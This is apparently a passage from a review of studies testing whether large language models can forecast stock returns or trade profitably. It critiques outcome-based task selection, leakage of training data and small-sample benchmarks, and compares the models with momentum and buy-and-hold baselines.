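Guo and colleagues report much better results on S&P 500 stocks, but they selected the tasks knowing the outcomes. They asked each model to forecast a stock's return from a given date over a given horizon. The model had 11 tools for looking up prices, technical indicators, comparisons with other stocks and any of about 2.1 million news articles, and the tools returned only what was available on that date. The main test has 396 tasks with dates from May 2025 to June 2026.

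With p for the forecast and y for the actual return, a forecast in the right direction scores

100 × 2 × min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|),

and a forecast in the wrong direction scores zero. If the stock rises 5%, a forecast of +3% scores 75, +0.5% scores 18 and −1% scores nothing.

GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 predicted the right direction on 78% to 82% of the selected tasks. Selection can produce such figures. Suppose the evidence in 400 tasks points clearly up or down but is right only half the time. If a researcher keeps only the 200 tasks in which it was right, a model that simply follows the evidence will be right on all of them. An investor can't apply this filter, because it requires knowing the outcomes in advance.

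Guo and colleagues also scored every candidate task for the last test period, March to June 2026. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Forecaster | 130 selected tasks | All 412 candidates | 282 rejected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 54.2 | 35.2 | 26.4 |
| Momentum rule | 42.5 | 28.3 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.6 | 26.6 | 21.0 |
| Trained 8B model | 46.5 | 25.9 | 16.4 |
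| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2 | 25.3 | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.1 | 19.3 | 15.2 |

On all candidates, the frontier models scored below a simple rule that extrapolates recent price moves. A forecaster who gets half the directions right, and scores 55 on average when right, ends up with 27.5, so GPT-5.6's score of 26.6 doesn't mean it was wrong on three quarters of the tasks. In one check on the selected tasks, the researchers randomly reassigned the trained 8B model's forecasts to other tasks with the same horizon. The reassigned forecasts scored 28.3 and got the direction right 51.2% of the time. The frontier models' scores of 19 to 27 on all candidates are therefore no evidence that they could predict direction.

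The trained 30B model's score of 35.2 is more impressive, but it may reflect skill at predicting the size of moves rather than their direction. When this model got the direction right in the main test, its forecasts scored 69.8 on average. At that average, it would score 35.2 by getting the direction right only 50.4% of the time. If its size forecasts were worse on the full set, its true directional accuracy is higher. This is likely, because the other forecasters' scores also fell sharply. Publishing directional accuracy for all 412 candidates would show whether the model can predict direction.

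### What training changed

Guo and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, on tasks from 2011 to 2023. They first trained the models to imitate 3,631 worked examples from a teacher model that had access to the outcomes. The researchers removed examples that revealed future information. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the score.

| | 8B before | 8B after | 30B before | 30B after |
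|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct directions | 65.1% | 72.1% | 67.9% | 78.3% |
| Average score when the direction is right | 36.8 | 65.2 | 40.3 | 69.8 |
| Share of forecasts that say "up" | 76% | 55% | 72% | 54% |
| Typical forecast size relative to the actual move | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

About four fifths of the improvement in the overall score came from better forecasts of the size of moves. The untrained models predicted moves far smaller than those that happened. Multiplying the untrained 8B model's forecasts by the best constant for each horizon raised its score from 24.0 to 34.2, still well below the 47.0 it reached with training.

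Training also made the 8B model look up more information, raising its median number of tool calls from 4 to 17, but better use of the evidence seems to have mattered more. When both models used the evidence the trained one had gathered, the untrained model scored 31.2 and the trained model scored 44.6. However, the training tasks went through the same kind of filter as the test tasks. The models may therefore have learned to follow evidence confidently, which helps on filtered tasks but may not help in the real market. The 8B model's results fit this explanation, since it beat momentum on the selected tasks but lost to it on the full set.

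Leakage probably helped the frontier models early in the test. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, after most of the forecast dates. Their scores on the selected tasks fell by about 15 to 45 points between the first test period, in mid-2025, and the last, while momentum stayed near 42 and the trained models lost only two or three points. Qwen3 came out two days before the first test date, so it could not have been trained on the outcomes.

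Guo and colleagues describe the frontier models' decline as a weakness, but we would also expect it if the models' training data covered 2025 better than 2026. Such models can remember past price moves. When Jackson Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, it named the right direction 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. The last period is the least likely to be covered by the frontier models' training data, and momentum beat all three models in that period, even on the selected tasks.

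### Trading on later data

Other researchers let models manage a portfolio, either live or in a replay of recent months. In a live test, the models make decisions before the outcomes occur, so the outcomes can't be in their training data. But a live test can't be repeated, so models released later can't be added to the comparison.

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed four months of 2025 with 20 stocks from the Dow Jones index. The models received daily prices, company figures and news, and traded without trading costs. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models divided their money among 15 US stocks and cash over 50 days of live trading. Jackson Wang replayed 2020, 2022 and most of 2026 for six models that traded 56 large US stocks once a week.

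| Test | Trading days | Models' returns | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StockBench*, March to June 2025 | 82 | −2.8% to +2.5% | +0.4% |
| *LiveTradeBench*, August to October 2025 | 50 | +1.8% to +6.3% | Not in the results |
| Jackson Wang, January to November 2026 | 217 | −0.6% to +8.1% | +12.1% |

In their abstract, Chen, Yao and colleagues write that most models struggled to beat buy and hold, but 8 of the 13 in their table had a higher return. Their margins of up to 2.1 points mean little, because chance could easily produce a gap of about 2.9 points over 82 days, even if a portfolio's return differs from buy and hold with a standard deviation of only 5% a year. Results also varied with the market's direction. All the models did worse than buy and hold in a test on falling prices from January to April 2025, and better in a test on rising prices from May to August.

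All 21 models in *LiveTradeBench* made money, which suggests a rising market more than skill. Yu and colleagues report that the portfolios gained on 50% to 65% of days. That does not measure directional accuracy, because a portfolio that always holds stocks gains on most days when the market does, whatever the model predicts. The annual Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.60 to 2.64, but over 50 days each has a standard error of about 2.2.

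To check whether the models were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if every decision had taken effect several days late. Long delays lowered returns, so they concluded that the decisions used current information. But for stocks, a two-day delay slightly improved the result. Their formula also drops days from both ends of the test as the delay grows, so a 16-day delay leaves only 18 of the 50 days. In a rising market, fewer days mean a lower total return even if the decisions have no predictive value.

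Jackson Wang's test provides the strongest evidence of the three because it separates stock picking from market exposure. The models held only 57% of their money in stocks in 2026. Putting 57% in the S&P 500 fund SPY would have earned about 7%, roughly what four of the six models earned. In 91 runs across the three periods, no model had a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained. About half of the 9,101 purchases and sales turned out well relative to SPY over the next five days. Removing the news did not measurably change returns.

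The share of money a model puts in stocks is also an implicit forecast of the market. In the crash of 2020, the models had 69% in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. They followed the trend down and then missed much of the rebound. They did badly even though all six have training data from after 2020 and could have recalled what happened.

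Simple rules are a tougher comparison than buy and hold. Zhang and Zhang note that rules based on standard technical indicators could probably match the gains reported for some LLM methods, yet many studies omit such rules. A trend-following rule in Jackson Wang's test returned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any model. Single runs are also unreliable. Changing only the random seed shifted a model's return by an average of 5.2 percentage points, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Most live contests run each model only once.

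A good live record may not involve a language model. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with LLM analysts that traded with simulated money. Its account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for SPY, but the system used fixed backup rules in place of the analysts throughout. The account also fell as much as 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for SPY. When Jia and colleagues reconstructed the period with and without the LLMs, the versions returned between 55.5% and 58.7%, so the LLMs made little difference.

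There is less evidence from China. *AI-Trader* (2025) covers mainland Chinese shares as well as US stocks and cryptocurrencies, and reports that models beat the market more easily in highly liquid markets than in "policy-driven environments". *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced a live contest across several markets, but the contest had run for only two months at the time. Both papers measure trading results, which can't be converted into accuracy at forecasting the CSI 300.

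### Live calls on individual stocks

Zhang's record of daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks comes closest to a live test of whether models can predict the direction of a stock's price. It contains "buy" and "sell" calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. Zhang scored each call against the stock's move over the next 20 days in the record, about a month. He also split the dates by whether the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over the previous 20 days, which a forecaster would have known at the time.

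The base rate covers all 24 stocks. The chance agreement is calculated from it and the share of "buy" calls.

| Model | Nasdaq-100 over the previous 20 days | "Buy" calls | Accuracy | Base rate | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Had not fallen | 100% | 48.1% | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| Gemini | Had not fallen | 97% | 49.7% | 53.2% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek | Had not fallen | 82% | 55.8% | 53.2% | 52.0% |
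| Claude | Had fallen | 98% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| Gemini | Had fallen | 88% | 64.0% | 61.9% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek | Had fallen | 68% | 62.1% | 61.9% | 54.3% |

Almost all of Claude's and Gemini's answers were "buy", so their accuracy depended mostly on how many stocks rose. DeepSeek's results are more interesting because it gave enough "sell" answers to be wrong in both directions. It beat chance agreement by about 4 points when the index had not fallen and by 8 points when it had, but when the index had fallen it barely beat always answering "buy".

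Zhang describes DeepSeek's share of "sell" calls as a borderline signal of the market's next move. But the nine months contain only about eight separate 20-day windows, and DeepSeek shifted most clearly towards "sell" calls in the last months, when the market was falling. The Nasdaq-100 lost 19.7% between October 7 and November 20, so a single well-timed shift could account for much of DeepSeek's lead.
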